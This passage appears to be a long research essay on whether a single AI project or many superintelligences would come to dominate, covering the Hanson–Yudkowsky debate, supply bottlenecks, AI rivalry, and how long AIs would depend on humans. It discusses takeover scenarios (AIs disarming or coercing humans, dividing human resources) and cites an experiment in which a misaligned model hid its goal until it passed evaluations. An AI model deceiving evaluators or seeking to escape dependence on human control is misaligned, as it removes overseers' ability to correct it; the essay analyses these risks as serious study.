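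On the same day, Hanson reposted parts of "Dreams of Autarky". In the comments he pointed out that different groups could automate different stages of production and ship parts to each other, so automating production doesn't mean doing all of it in one place. Yudkowsky replied that computers rarely send hard calculations to distant specialised processors, although sending data costs almost nothing. That was a fair observation in 2008, but now a question to a language model usually goes to specialised chips in a distant data centre.

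### Leaks, standards and secrets

Hanson also listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, several of which hold the leader back. If firms need inputs from one another, a winner's suppliers share in its gains. If information leaks, others copy the leader, which is easier when everyone uses the same standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and suggested additions, so the two disagreed mainly about how much each factor would matter for AI.

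According to Hanson, pioneers gained less from each great change than from the one before. Everyone alive today descends from at most a few thousand of the early humans who had the key improvements to the brain. When farming spread through Europe and Africa, only 20% to 50% of the later population descended from the invading farmers, because the locals learned to farm too. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson thought people had become better at sharing information, and that interdependent groups find it harder to displace one another.

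Yudkowsky (2013) gave a similar explanation of this pattern in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that other countries had produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans because genes for better brains didn't pass from humans to chimpanzees. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that a lead will grow if the leader's improvements can't reach the others.

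In 2008, Yudkowsky expected two AIs to be more like a chimpanzee and a human than like China and Australia. He thought AI designs would vary so much that two AIs that had each learned about apples would in effect store this knowledge in different languages. An AI would therefore find it easier to learn something afresh than to buy the knowledge from another. Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out in a wide variety of styles and then settles on a standard.

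Hanson was right about this. By the mid-2020s, nearly all leading language models used the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. One model can also learn from another's written output, as DeepSeek's small model did from R1's. Yudkowsky had already moved partway toward Hanson's view by 2013, partly because sharing methods had helped open-source chess programs improve faster.

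Shared standards make a leak more useful, but they don't ensure that one happens. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson said that companies try to keep secrets and fail, and that when a team has thirty insights the others lack, the others usually have thirty of their own. Yudkowsky answered that the US National Security Agency keeps secrets successfully, and that others could too if they spent more on it.

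How fast the leader improves probably matters more than either of these points. Suppose its secrets take six months to get out, so the followers can always do what the leader could do six months earlier. If the leader doubles its ability every two years, it stays only about 19% ahead. If it doubles its ability every month, the same six-month delay leaves it 64 times as capable as the followers.

A project might also sell its discoveries. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described a possible world in which an AI earns far more by selling an innovation to many others than by keeping it. He compared this to Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping the only copy. But King's readers don't use the book to compete with him. AI companies let customers use a model over the internet while keeping the model and its training method private. This earns them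 money for more computers, and their competitors learn much less than they would from the method.

Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI without human values would eventually stop trading anyway, for much the same reason that Armstrong's AI would seize a person's energy. In "Singletons Rule OK", he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local project the option of becoming a singleton. Whether the project takes that option depends on its goals and on any binding treaty it has already made. He believed sharing discoveries could prevent any one project from winning in nanotechnology, but that AI progress involved sudden jumps too large for sharing to help.

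Hanson objected that dependence rests partly on expectations. Companies let themselves depend on others because they expect others to do the same. If they come to believe that one of them means to take everything, they will stop trading and prepare to fight. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and Chinese companies put more effort into making their own. Dependence therefore slows a lone project most reliably when nobody is trying hard to escape it.

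### Faster alone or faster by trading

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman argues that a single project can win only if self-improvement is the fastest route to a better AI. If trading is faster, AIs that trade will overtake an AI that works alone, even if it improves itself very quickly, and their progress will stay tied to the rest of the economy.

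A project could trade with the rest of the world and still outgrow it. Suppose an AI working alone gets 10% better every month, and AIs that trade get 20% better. After a year, the solitary AI is 3.1 times as capable as it was at the start and the others are 8.9 times as capable, so it would have done better to trade. But a project could get the same 20% from trade as everyone else and add another 10 percentage points through improvements it keeps secret. After a year, it would be 2.6 times as capable as the AIs it traded with.

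Hoffman allows for this mixture in a simple model. An AI's intelligence depends on its software, S, which it has to improve for itself, and its hardware, H, which it can only buy. The AI tries to make

Sᵅ Hᵝ

as large as possible, where α and β measure how much software and hardware matter. It divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware. The best share of effort to spend on software turns out to be

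α / (α + β).

If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on each. If software matters three times as much, the AI should spend three quarters of its effort on software. The best split stays the same even if hardware steadily gets cheaper.

In this model, an AI keeps trading unless hardware makes no difference to it. It can still pull ahead, because its rivals have to buy hardware too. Hoffman says that an AI that puts most of its effort into private improvements begins to resemble the classic self-improving AI. The model leaves out the two ways suppliers could hold the AI back, which are refusing to sell to it and being unable to make as much hardware as it wants.

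### Improvement spread over many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether fast improvement requires a self-improving AI. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms, searching for better network designs and building tests. Different systems can automate different tasks, so no single system has to be able to do everything. As they automate more of the work, the whole collection of systems could improve extremely quickly without any one of them having to rewrite itself.

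Drexler argues that combining all these abilities in one agent would make it harder to build and would bring no advantage in return. For example, a translation program has no use for the machinery that trained it. People would therefore have superintelligent services before anybody built a superintelligent agent, and the agent would add little to what they already had.

This is a good argument against assuming that the improvement must happen inside one mind. It is less helpful on whether one project could get ahead, because a single company could own all the services. Drexler accepts that automated research could be strongly or weakly centralised. One of his examples suggests how a leading company might get further ahead. A developer of self-driving cars can collect the experience of its whole fleet, millions of miles a day, and use it to improve every car, so the company with the most cars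 would learn the fastest.

AI development since 2019 has matched only part of Drexler's description. Developers do improve models from outside and release them as fixed versions. But they have also found it worthwhile to train one general model to do many of the tasks he expected separate specialist systems to do. A company with the best general model gets better at most parts of AI research at once, so progress can more easily concentrate in that company.

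### What a bottleneck does to speed

Some of the work may depend on things that research can't speed up, no matter who owns the research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 70 are its own work and 30 are spent waiting for outside inputs such as chips. If AI makes the project's own work almost instantaneous, the 30 days of waiting remain, so the whole project runs at most 100/30, or about 3.3, times as fast.

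The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Sotala applied it to AI projects in his summary for Hanson and Yudkowsky. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

The table shows how much the whole speeds up for three different levels of dependence on outside inputs.

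| Share of work that doesn't speed up | Own work 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If 30% of the work is outside work that faster thinking can't speed up, almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold gain in thinking speed. Thinking 1,000 times as fast is hardly better than thinking 100 times as fast. If the step to superintelligence would take ten years at the ordinary pace, a project with this bottleneck would need at least three. That would rule out a takeover in a week, roughly what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

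But the bottleneck doesn't rule out a lone leader. A project that moves 3.3 times as fast as its rivals gains 2.3 years of progress on them every year. The bottleneck keeps rivals close only if they get the same speed-up or the leader's improvements leak to them quickly enough.

The calculation also assumes that the outside work never gets faster. If suppliers used AI to work twice as fast, the limit in the first row would rise from 3.3 to 6.7. The project would have a strong reason to help them do this, but its competitors would also benefit if they bought from the same suppliers. Alternatively, the project could do the work itself.

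### What it would take to replace the suppliers

In Yudkowsky's 2013 account, an AI could at first become more capable without new factories, by rewriting its software and buying or stealing time on many more computers. By the time these gains ran out, it would be clever enough to build its own infrastructure.

An audience member at the 2011 debate doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. He said that however fast an AI thought, it would still have to dig mines and build factories, which is slow. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine two aliens watching the first humans. One isn't worried, because human brains can't control ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, so humans will never grow new limbs or spit venom. But humans didn't need to control ribosomes. They built a different kind of factory, and did so far faster than evolution had produced ribosomes.

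The story is a good reply to the claim that an AI must do everything the way people do it now. It doesn't show how long the new way would take, which depends on what the AI is trying to replace.

Energy may be the easiest input. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites an analysis by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If it started with an average output of one megawatt and doubled every three weeks, it would take about 50 weeks to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, which is what the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The robots are an important assumption, since somebody would have to make them first.

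Chips look much harder to make independently. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has thousands of suppliers. To do without these companies, an AI would have to reproduce the supply chain or invent a different way of making computers. In Yudkowsky's example of a factory that makes 99% of its own parts, the missing 1% might be a small part of the factory's weight but most of the work of building it.

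Max More's point about waiting for experiments would apply even to an AI with its own laboratory. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might predict how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to companies that would return the proteins within 72 hours, and use these to build its first molecular machines. If this took 100 rounds of testing, each dependent on the last, the waiting alone would take 300 days. The AI could test many designs in each round or skip some rounds by predicting their results, though nobody knows how many it could skip.

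Part of this plan has come true. Since 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most proteins well, but nobody has used its predictions to build a general molecular factory. Designing a working machine is clearly much harder than predicting a protein's shape, though a superintelligence might still be able to do it. Hanson responded in 2008 that the story required an extreme degree of intelligence. An AI that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins would have to know enough to build a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

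Epoch AI makes a similar distinction between getting smarter and building things. It finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they could do all AI research, because the known bottlenecks may not be strong enough to prevent it. But it says almost nobody has worked out how long such AIs would need to develop particular technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology. It recommends choosing one technology, specifying the AIs' abilities and number, and then estimating the time and resources required. Until somebody does this for chip factories, any estimate of how long an AI would depend on its suppliers is mostly a guess.

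### Supplies and research in 2026

Yudkowsky expected a project to become dangerous once it had brought both its supplies and its research in-house. AI companies have made little progress toward supplying themselves. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

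This figure measures what the company has agreed to buy. It is strong evidence that a leading AI project depends on others for hardware and expects to for years. But it doesn't count against the project pulling ahead, because a company that has reserved more computers than its rivals may pull ahead through trade.

Even a well-funded project can't always get these supplies quickly. The International Energy Agency says that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, along with delays in connecting to the grid, are limiting the growth of data centres. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support. These shortages affect the whole industry and make it harder for any project to grow explosively, but they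 could widen the gap between a company that already has its chips and one that is still waiting.

The supplies are also growing, although the simple bottleneck calculation treats them as fixed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is very fast for a manufacturing industry, though slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023.

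Research is moving inside much faster. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. The figure measures who leads the work, not how much faster it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. If its share reached 90%, research would go at most ten times as fast by the same calculation.

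There is also some direct evidence of faster progress. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and loss implied a slowdown.

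This is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside inputs already hold progress to a fixed pace. But the loss doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI researchers and how much from better data, more chips or human ideas. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the loss also misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

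METR's result covers only one company, which is the more important limitation for the question of a lone project. If all the leading companies are speeding up together, this is the kind of growth Hanson thought possible, even if it is much faster than he expected. Yudkowsky's scenario requires one company's lead over the others to keep growing, and we can't tell from a rapid fall in loss at OpenAI whether that is happening without comparable figures from its competitors.

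## What the answer implies for a lone AI and for humans

Even good figures on every company's progress would not settle how many superintelligences there will be in the end. Dai (2002), in *Post Singularity Earth*, a message to the Extropians list, divided the possible outcomes into four:

- A singleton: there is one superintelligence, and it never reproduces because it can't be sure how its offspring would behave.
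- A "happy family": there are several, all perfectly friendly with each other. They may have arrived at the same goals, or a common ancestor may have built in altruism towards kin.
- Violent competition: superintelligences fight over resources.
- Non-violent competition: they compete but don't fight, for example because defence is much easier than attack.

Dai had seen no convincing argument that any of these was more likely than the others. The list covers only the physical world, because a superintelligence that controlled everything could still run a competition inside a simulation.

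The four outcomes depend more on whether superintelligences share goals and whether they would gain by attacking than on whether they need one another. None depends directly on that need. Two superintelligences could have no use for each other and still fight over the same star.

### Whether a singleton would last

Leitl (2002) had ruled out the first outcome the day before, in the message where he called singletons "unphysical". He thought most designs would never get going and nearly all the rest would "explode in Blight", a reference to a malign superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels. A tiny fraction of singletons might become stable, he thought, but they would stagnate. He instead expected successive waves of colonising beings, like the species that colonise bare ground after a volcanic eruption.

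Dai pointed out that Vinge's Blight is itself either a singleton or a happy family, which makes it an odd reason to think singletons impossible. He asked why a singleton would have to reproduce and why its offspring would have to compete. He also doubted that successive waves would occur, because by the time a second wave arrived, the first could have developed the same technology independently and would have the defender's advantage.

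Leitl's usual answer was natural selection, but a mind that never makes an independent copy of itself gives selection nothing to work on.

Bradbury (2002) thought reproduction would be difficult for a mind that used all the matter and energy of a solar system. It would have to wait until it came close to enough material for a second mind, and steering something that large takes a very long time. Mining a star for its matter would probably take millions of years. These difficulties apply only if the parent wants to deliver a full-sized child. It could instead send a small seed that grows at its destination, and Bradbury's own argument relied on such seeds two days later.

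Bradbury believed superintelligences would leave each other alone because it was futile to attack a civilisation that had mature nanotechnology and had had time to build "berserker-bots" for revenge. Dai objected that if the attacker struck unnoticed, the victim's machines would not know whom to punish. In Bradbury's reply of 17 May, the victim has hidden seeds in launchers that fire when the signal from home stops. The launchers then blow themselves up, destroying any record of where they aimed. Each seed drifts silently until nobody can detect it, settles on a small piece of matter, and builds ever more intelligent machines while it watches where the stolen material goes.

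The attacker doesn't have to know where the seeds are, only that they may exist. If an attack brings in G, and retaliation would cost L and has a probability of q, the attack pays only if

G > qL.

A superintelligence that saw only a 1% chance of retaliation would hold back if retaliation would make it lose more than 100 times what it stood to gain. A mind that expects to live for a trillion years has a great deal to lose. The scheme is also dangerous, because a broken transmitter could launch the seeds when nobody had attacked.

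### Needing others and ruling them

If Bradbury was right about defence, superintelligences around different stars would always have rivals but need nothing from them. A superintelligence could also have no rivals and still need other minds.

| | Other minds can resist it | No other mind can resist it |
|---|---|---|
| It needs what others make | It has to trade or fight | It can command its suppliers |
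| It needs nothing from others | It still has to guard against them | It can ignore them or get rid of them |

The economic debate was mostly about which row a superintelligence would be in. Whether it rules alone depends on the column.

As Blenkinsop's example of a coup suggested, rulers can depend on the people they control. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for nearly everything they sold, but that dependence did not free the people they enslaved. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Dependence on suppliers therefore prevents a lone AI from ruling only if the suppliers can refuse to work for it and survive.

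### A society of competitors

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined a virtual world of superintelligent software minds that design their own successors. Their makers may have given them different goals, but computing power is limited, and the minds that want it most tend to get it. These minds spread and the others die out. Soon nearly all the minds aim to acquire resources, and they refrain from hostility only where it would harm them. Hutter notes that humans have mostly replaced war with economic competition for a similar reason, since modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides.

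Suppose resource-seeking AIs start with 1% of all computing power. If their computing power grows by 10% a month and everyone else's grows by 5%, they would have 99% of the total after about 16 and a half years.

However, an AI with kinder goals can also gather resources first and use them later. If it grows just as fast, competition won't eliminate it. Looking after people does put an AI at a disadvantage, because it uses resources early, but how much depends on the amount used. If it reduced the AI's growth only from 10% to 9.99% a month, the resource-seekers would need more than 8,000 years to go from a 1% share to 99%. A large AI economy could feed everyone on Earth with a very small part of its output, so competition alone may threaten people much more slowly than Hutter's account suggests.

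Hutter also expected competition to make minds more intelligent, until they resembled AIXI, a mathematical ideal of the most intelligent possible agent that no real computer could run. It isn't clear that a society of such minds would last. Hutter says a tiny difference in intelligence might decide who survives at that level, so the competition could end with one winner.

He also described more peaceful worlds, with a powerful world government or a single mind from the start, but set them aside to consider only worlds shaped by evolution. His paper therefore explains what many superintelligences might do to each other, but not why there would be many.

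Hutter thought the main question for humans was whether the AIs would expand. If the AIs only made better use of a fixed amount of matter, people could watch from a safe distance, though they would soon understand none of it. If the AIs turned more and more matter into computers, people would compete with them for it and lose. People could flee at first, but eventually the AIs would expand too fast for anyone to escape. Neither case depends on how many AIs there are.

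### Leitl's conditions for cooperation

In September 2000, J. R. Molloy told the Extropians mailing list that a large population of AIs would be safer than one. Developers could copy an AI millions of times, let the copies compete for the right to reproduce, and terminate any that seemed unfriendly. Molloy argued that after many generations, the survivors would be more trustworthy than any human.

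Leitl (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that for cooperation to appear, agents have to deal with each other repeatedly, recognise those they have dealt with before, and measurably gain from cooperating on both sides. A village baker and his regular customer meet all three conditions. If he sells her stale bread, she will know whom to blame and buy elsewhere.

Leitl thought humans would fail the third condition because a superintelligence would gain nothing measurable from us, just as we gain nothing from an ant colony under a tree three streets away. He wrote that such a mind would see us as either hostile or insignificant.

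The other two conditions are also less secure than he allowed. An AI that cheated somebody could return as a new copy under another name, and people might not recognise it. Repeated dealings end if one side can permanently disarm the other.

But unlike ants, people who have built one superintelligence can probably build a second. That would make us a threat to a young superintelligence, giving it a reason to negotiate with us but also a reason to disarm us. Once it had disarmed us, we would be like the ants. Our bargaining power could therefore last only until one AI controls the world's large computers.

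Leitl also asked how anyone could supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would turn hostile in any situation. Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately misaligned a version of Claude, which then decided to hide its true goal until it had passed all its evaluations. Molloy's method would have let this model reproduce, because the method selects for AIs that seem friendly while people are checking.

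### Paperclips and staples

In his letter to Drexler in *One or more AIs??*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that fair rules among rival AIs would not necessarily cover humans. If one AI cares only about paperclips and another, roughly as powerful, cares only about staples, they might agree to split the solar system because war would damage both. But each would do better if they also split whatever humans were using.

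If humans hold a fraction h of all resources and N equal AIs share the rest, taking the human share gives each AI an extra

h / N.

A thousand AIs would each gain less from overpowering us than two would, but each would also bear less of the burden, so if an attack is worthwhile for one AI, it is also worthwhile for a thousand that can cooperate.

Humans often extend their rules to people who can't enforce them, but Yudkowsky thought the two AIs would lack the evolved sense of fairness behind this. They would calculate a fair compromise between making paperclips and making staples, and to us the result would look much like a single AI that wanted both. Yudkowsky concluded that getting AIs to treat humans well is the same problem with a thousand AIs as with one.

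He considered the possibility that humans might threaten both AIs, and replied that the same threat would work against a single AI with both goals. That may be true, but the argument doesn't extend to offers of help. If the two AIs were in conflict and almost equally strong, people could offer to support whichever treated them better. A single AI with both goals would have no opponent for them to support. People would keep this advantage until the AIs reached an agreement or human help became too weak to affect the outcome.

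Numbers also matter if the AIs differ in what they care about. Suppose each AI has an independent chance q of caring about people. The chance that at least one of N does is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If each AI independently has a chance q of 10% of caring about humans, the chance that at least one cares is 10% with one AI and 65% with ten. An AI that cared could ask for the Earth as part of its share, and the others might well agree, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But having ten AIs also makes it more likely that at least one would release a plague.

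In practice, the chances would hardly be independent. In his interview with Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything. If all ten came from similar training and had the same flaw, the chance that any of them cared about people would fall back towards 10%.

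Governments may be unintentionally counting on rivalry between AIs. *Could a company overpower nations* considers a future where AI systems run both the American and the Chinese armed forces. If both systems were severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. Aligned AIs would not necessarily bring peace. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two hostile groups of people each had an AI that served their own narrow interests, the AIs would be in conflict too.

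### Eggs from a hen

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's central claim as the view that by default we will lose control of superhuman AI. An online supplement to the book updates the older arguments.

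The book's scenario has only one AI, which the supplement calls Sable, at the highest level. The supplement's *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if each produces 1.02, it explodes. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the first reaction would be over within 500 generations, while the second would reach about 20 million neutrons. Similarly, a slightly better AI might be the first to cross an important threshold and leave the others far behind.

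The supplement also mentions that ChatGPT was almost alone in its class at its release, but acknowledges that competitors caught up. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is a single leading AI, but they don't think the number of AIs matters much to humans unless one of the AIs already cares about us.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the supplement, considers the case of many AIs. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without declaring that most of the Earth belongs to humans. An AI that saw another AI steal from humans wouldn't conclude that the thief would also steal from AIs, just as you wouldn't expect a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn to rob you.

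This is persuasive partly because people have treated other people the same way. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. The powers could largely trust each other to respect their claims, even as they ignored the claims of everyone who lived there.

The supplement adds that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy. Humans could not join such arrangements, because we couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat us. But AIs can't reliably verify each other yet either. Until they can, they may find human courts and contracts useful for dealing with each other, which would give them a reason to maintain the legal system that also protects humans. That protection could end as soon as AIs had a better way to trust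 one another, and it might be too weak even before then if they could run their own courts.

The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. The mice choose by running across a board, and humans are supposed to obey. Nobody can say how the arrangement would end, but we would expect the humans to have almost all the power before long.

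Weak owners sometimes keep their property. Small children and people with dementia own houses that stronger adults could easily take but mostly don't, because other adults enforce the law, care about the owners, and were once children themselves. A superintelligence would never have been in our position, so its concern for us would have to come from its training.

### How long AIs will need people

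Rivalry between AIs therefore offers people only limited protection. AIs might also keep us alive because they need us. Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines will need humans to help them reproduce. Kaj Sotala cited Butler in a LessWrong post, *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, and asked readers for reasons to think that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity. Sotala was sure he had heard the claim more often, but had only two sources for it.

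One reader had interviewed Vinge, who gave two more reasons. Removing every dependency from a complicated system is very hard, so machines might still need us in ways they had overlooked. People are also a kind of backup, because if all the machines disappeared, we would eventually build up to a singularity again.

A cautious AI might wait in case it depends on people in ways it doesn't know about, but only until it had tested whether it could run part of its economy without them. The need for a backup could last indefinitely, but it wouldn't require eight billion people, and a few thousand on an island might be enough. Another reader suggested that detailed scans and blueprints of humanity would take few resources to store. A third pointed out that AIs that need humans may still treat them badly, as the Blight did with the other intelligent beings it needed.

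Butler's argument is the one that applies today. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the robots that did all this. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

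In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee was far more doubtful. He gave less than a 10% chance that AI would stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts are about the physical world. Robot hands are much clumsier than human ones, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week isn't worth using. A lot of knowledge about making chips exists only in the heads of experienced workers. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AIs will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

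Suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoid robots in the first year and AIs need 100 million. If production doubles every year, it takes a little over 13 years to make that many, and if production triples, it takes about nine. Both figures assume that the robots are good enough to begin with and don't wear out, which Lee disputes, so the arithmetic doesn't settle the disagreement. Cotra also thinks AIs might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves.

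Even on Lee's timetable, humans could lose their bargaining power much earlier. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Forty million would be about one person in 200, although those workers also need farmers, doctors and teachers. As the number falls, an AI can more easily bribe or coerce everyone it needs. Tens of millions of people in many countries could bring an AI down by refusing to work, but a thousand people in one place might be unable to refuse.

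Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its orders. He thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people. But it would still take tens of millions of them, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the automation of any industry into three stages, which also indicate how much a strike by all humans would achieve.

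| Stage | What happens if all the people stop work |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Output stops |
| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps drastically, but doesn't stop |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the AIs stopped |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

In 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The production of chips, power and robots would reach these milestones later. People who make these things could therefore still delay an AI project for some time after its human researchers no longer could.

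### Institutions with humans in them

Some writers hope to use this time to build institutions that will outlast it. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* predicts that a variety of AIs will recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. Bayesian Investor's response, *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), raises the worry that AIs could keep each other in check and still act as one unchecked government towards humans.

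Evans and colleagues try to avoid this by giving both humans and AIs a place in the institutions, so that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, regulates itself. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments of an AI in the executive branch. They compare this to a courtroom, which works because the judge, lawyers and jury have clear roles, whoever fills them.

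This is sensible advice for the AIs that governments and companies use now. It doesn't require anyone to solve alignment perfectly, because one system can catch another's faults as long as it doesn't share them. But the essay is less convincing about why humans would keep a role. It ridicules the idea of a financial regulator sending business graduates with spreadsheets to police trading platforms that use AI. If people are already too slow for that job, they won't be much use for auditing a superintelligence.

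A superintelligence may not need humans for their different perspective, which is the usual reason given for why they would be useful to it. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could design AI advisers that are far more diverse than humans and take fewer resources to run. Nobody has shown that it could, but people who counted on their perspective to keep them useful would be relying on it being unable to. In chess, a human and an AI together already play worse than the AI alone.

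The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) thinks powerful AIs might choose to preserve diversity. He suggests that they would look at the apparently empty universe and conclude that most civilisations fell under a single hierarchy and stagnated. To avoid the same fate, they might keep many kinds of AI to hold each other accountable, and include humans as far as we could take part. Brin admits that this arrangement would be inconvenient for an AI that already had a monopoly. The universe may also look empty for many other reasons, such as life being rare.

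People don't have to be the best at a job to have authority over it. Shareholders who know nothing about engineering can dismiss a company's engineers, because the law gives them that right and the police will enforce it. Similarly, humans could keep a veto over AIs long after they stopped contributing to the work. People could probably enforce that veto themselves until AIs could run the power stations and chip factories without them. After that, it would last only as long as the most powerful AIs wanted to respect it.
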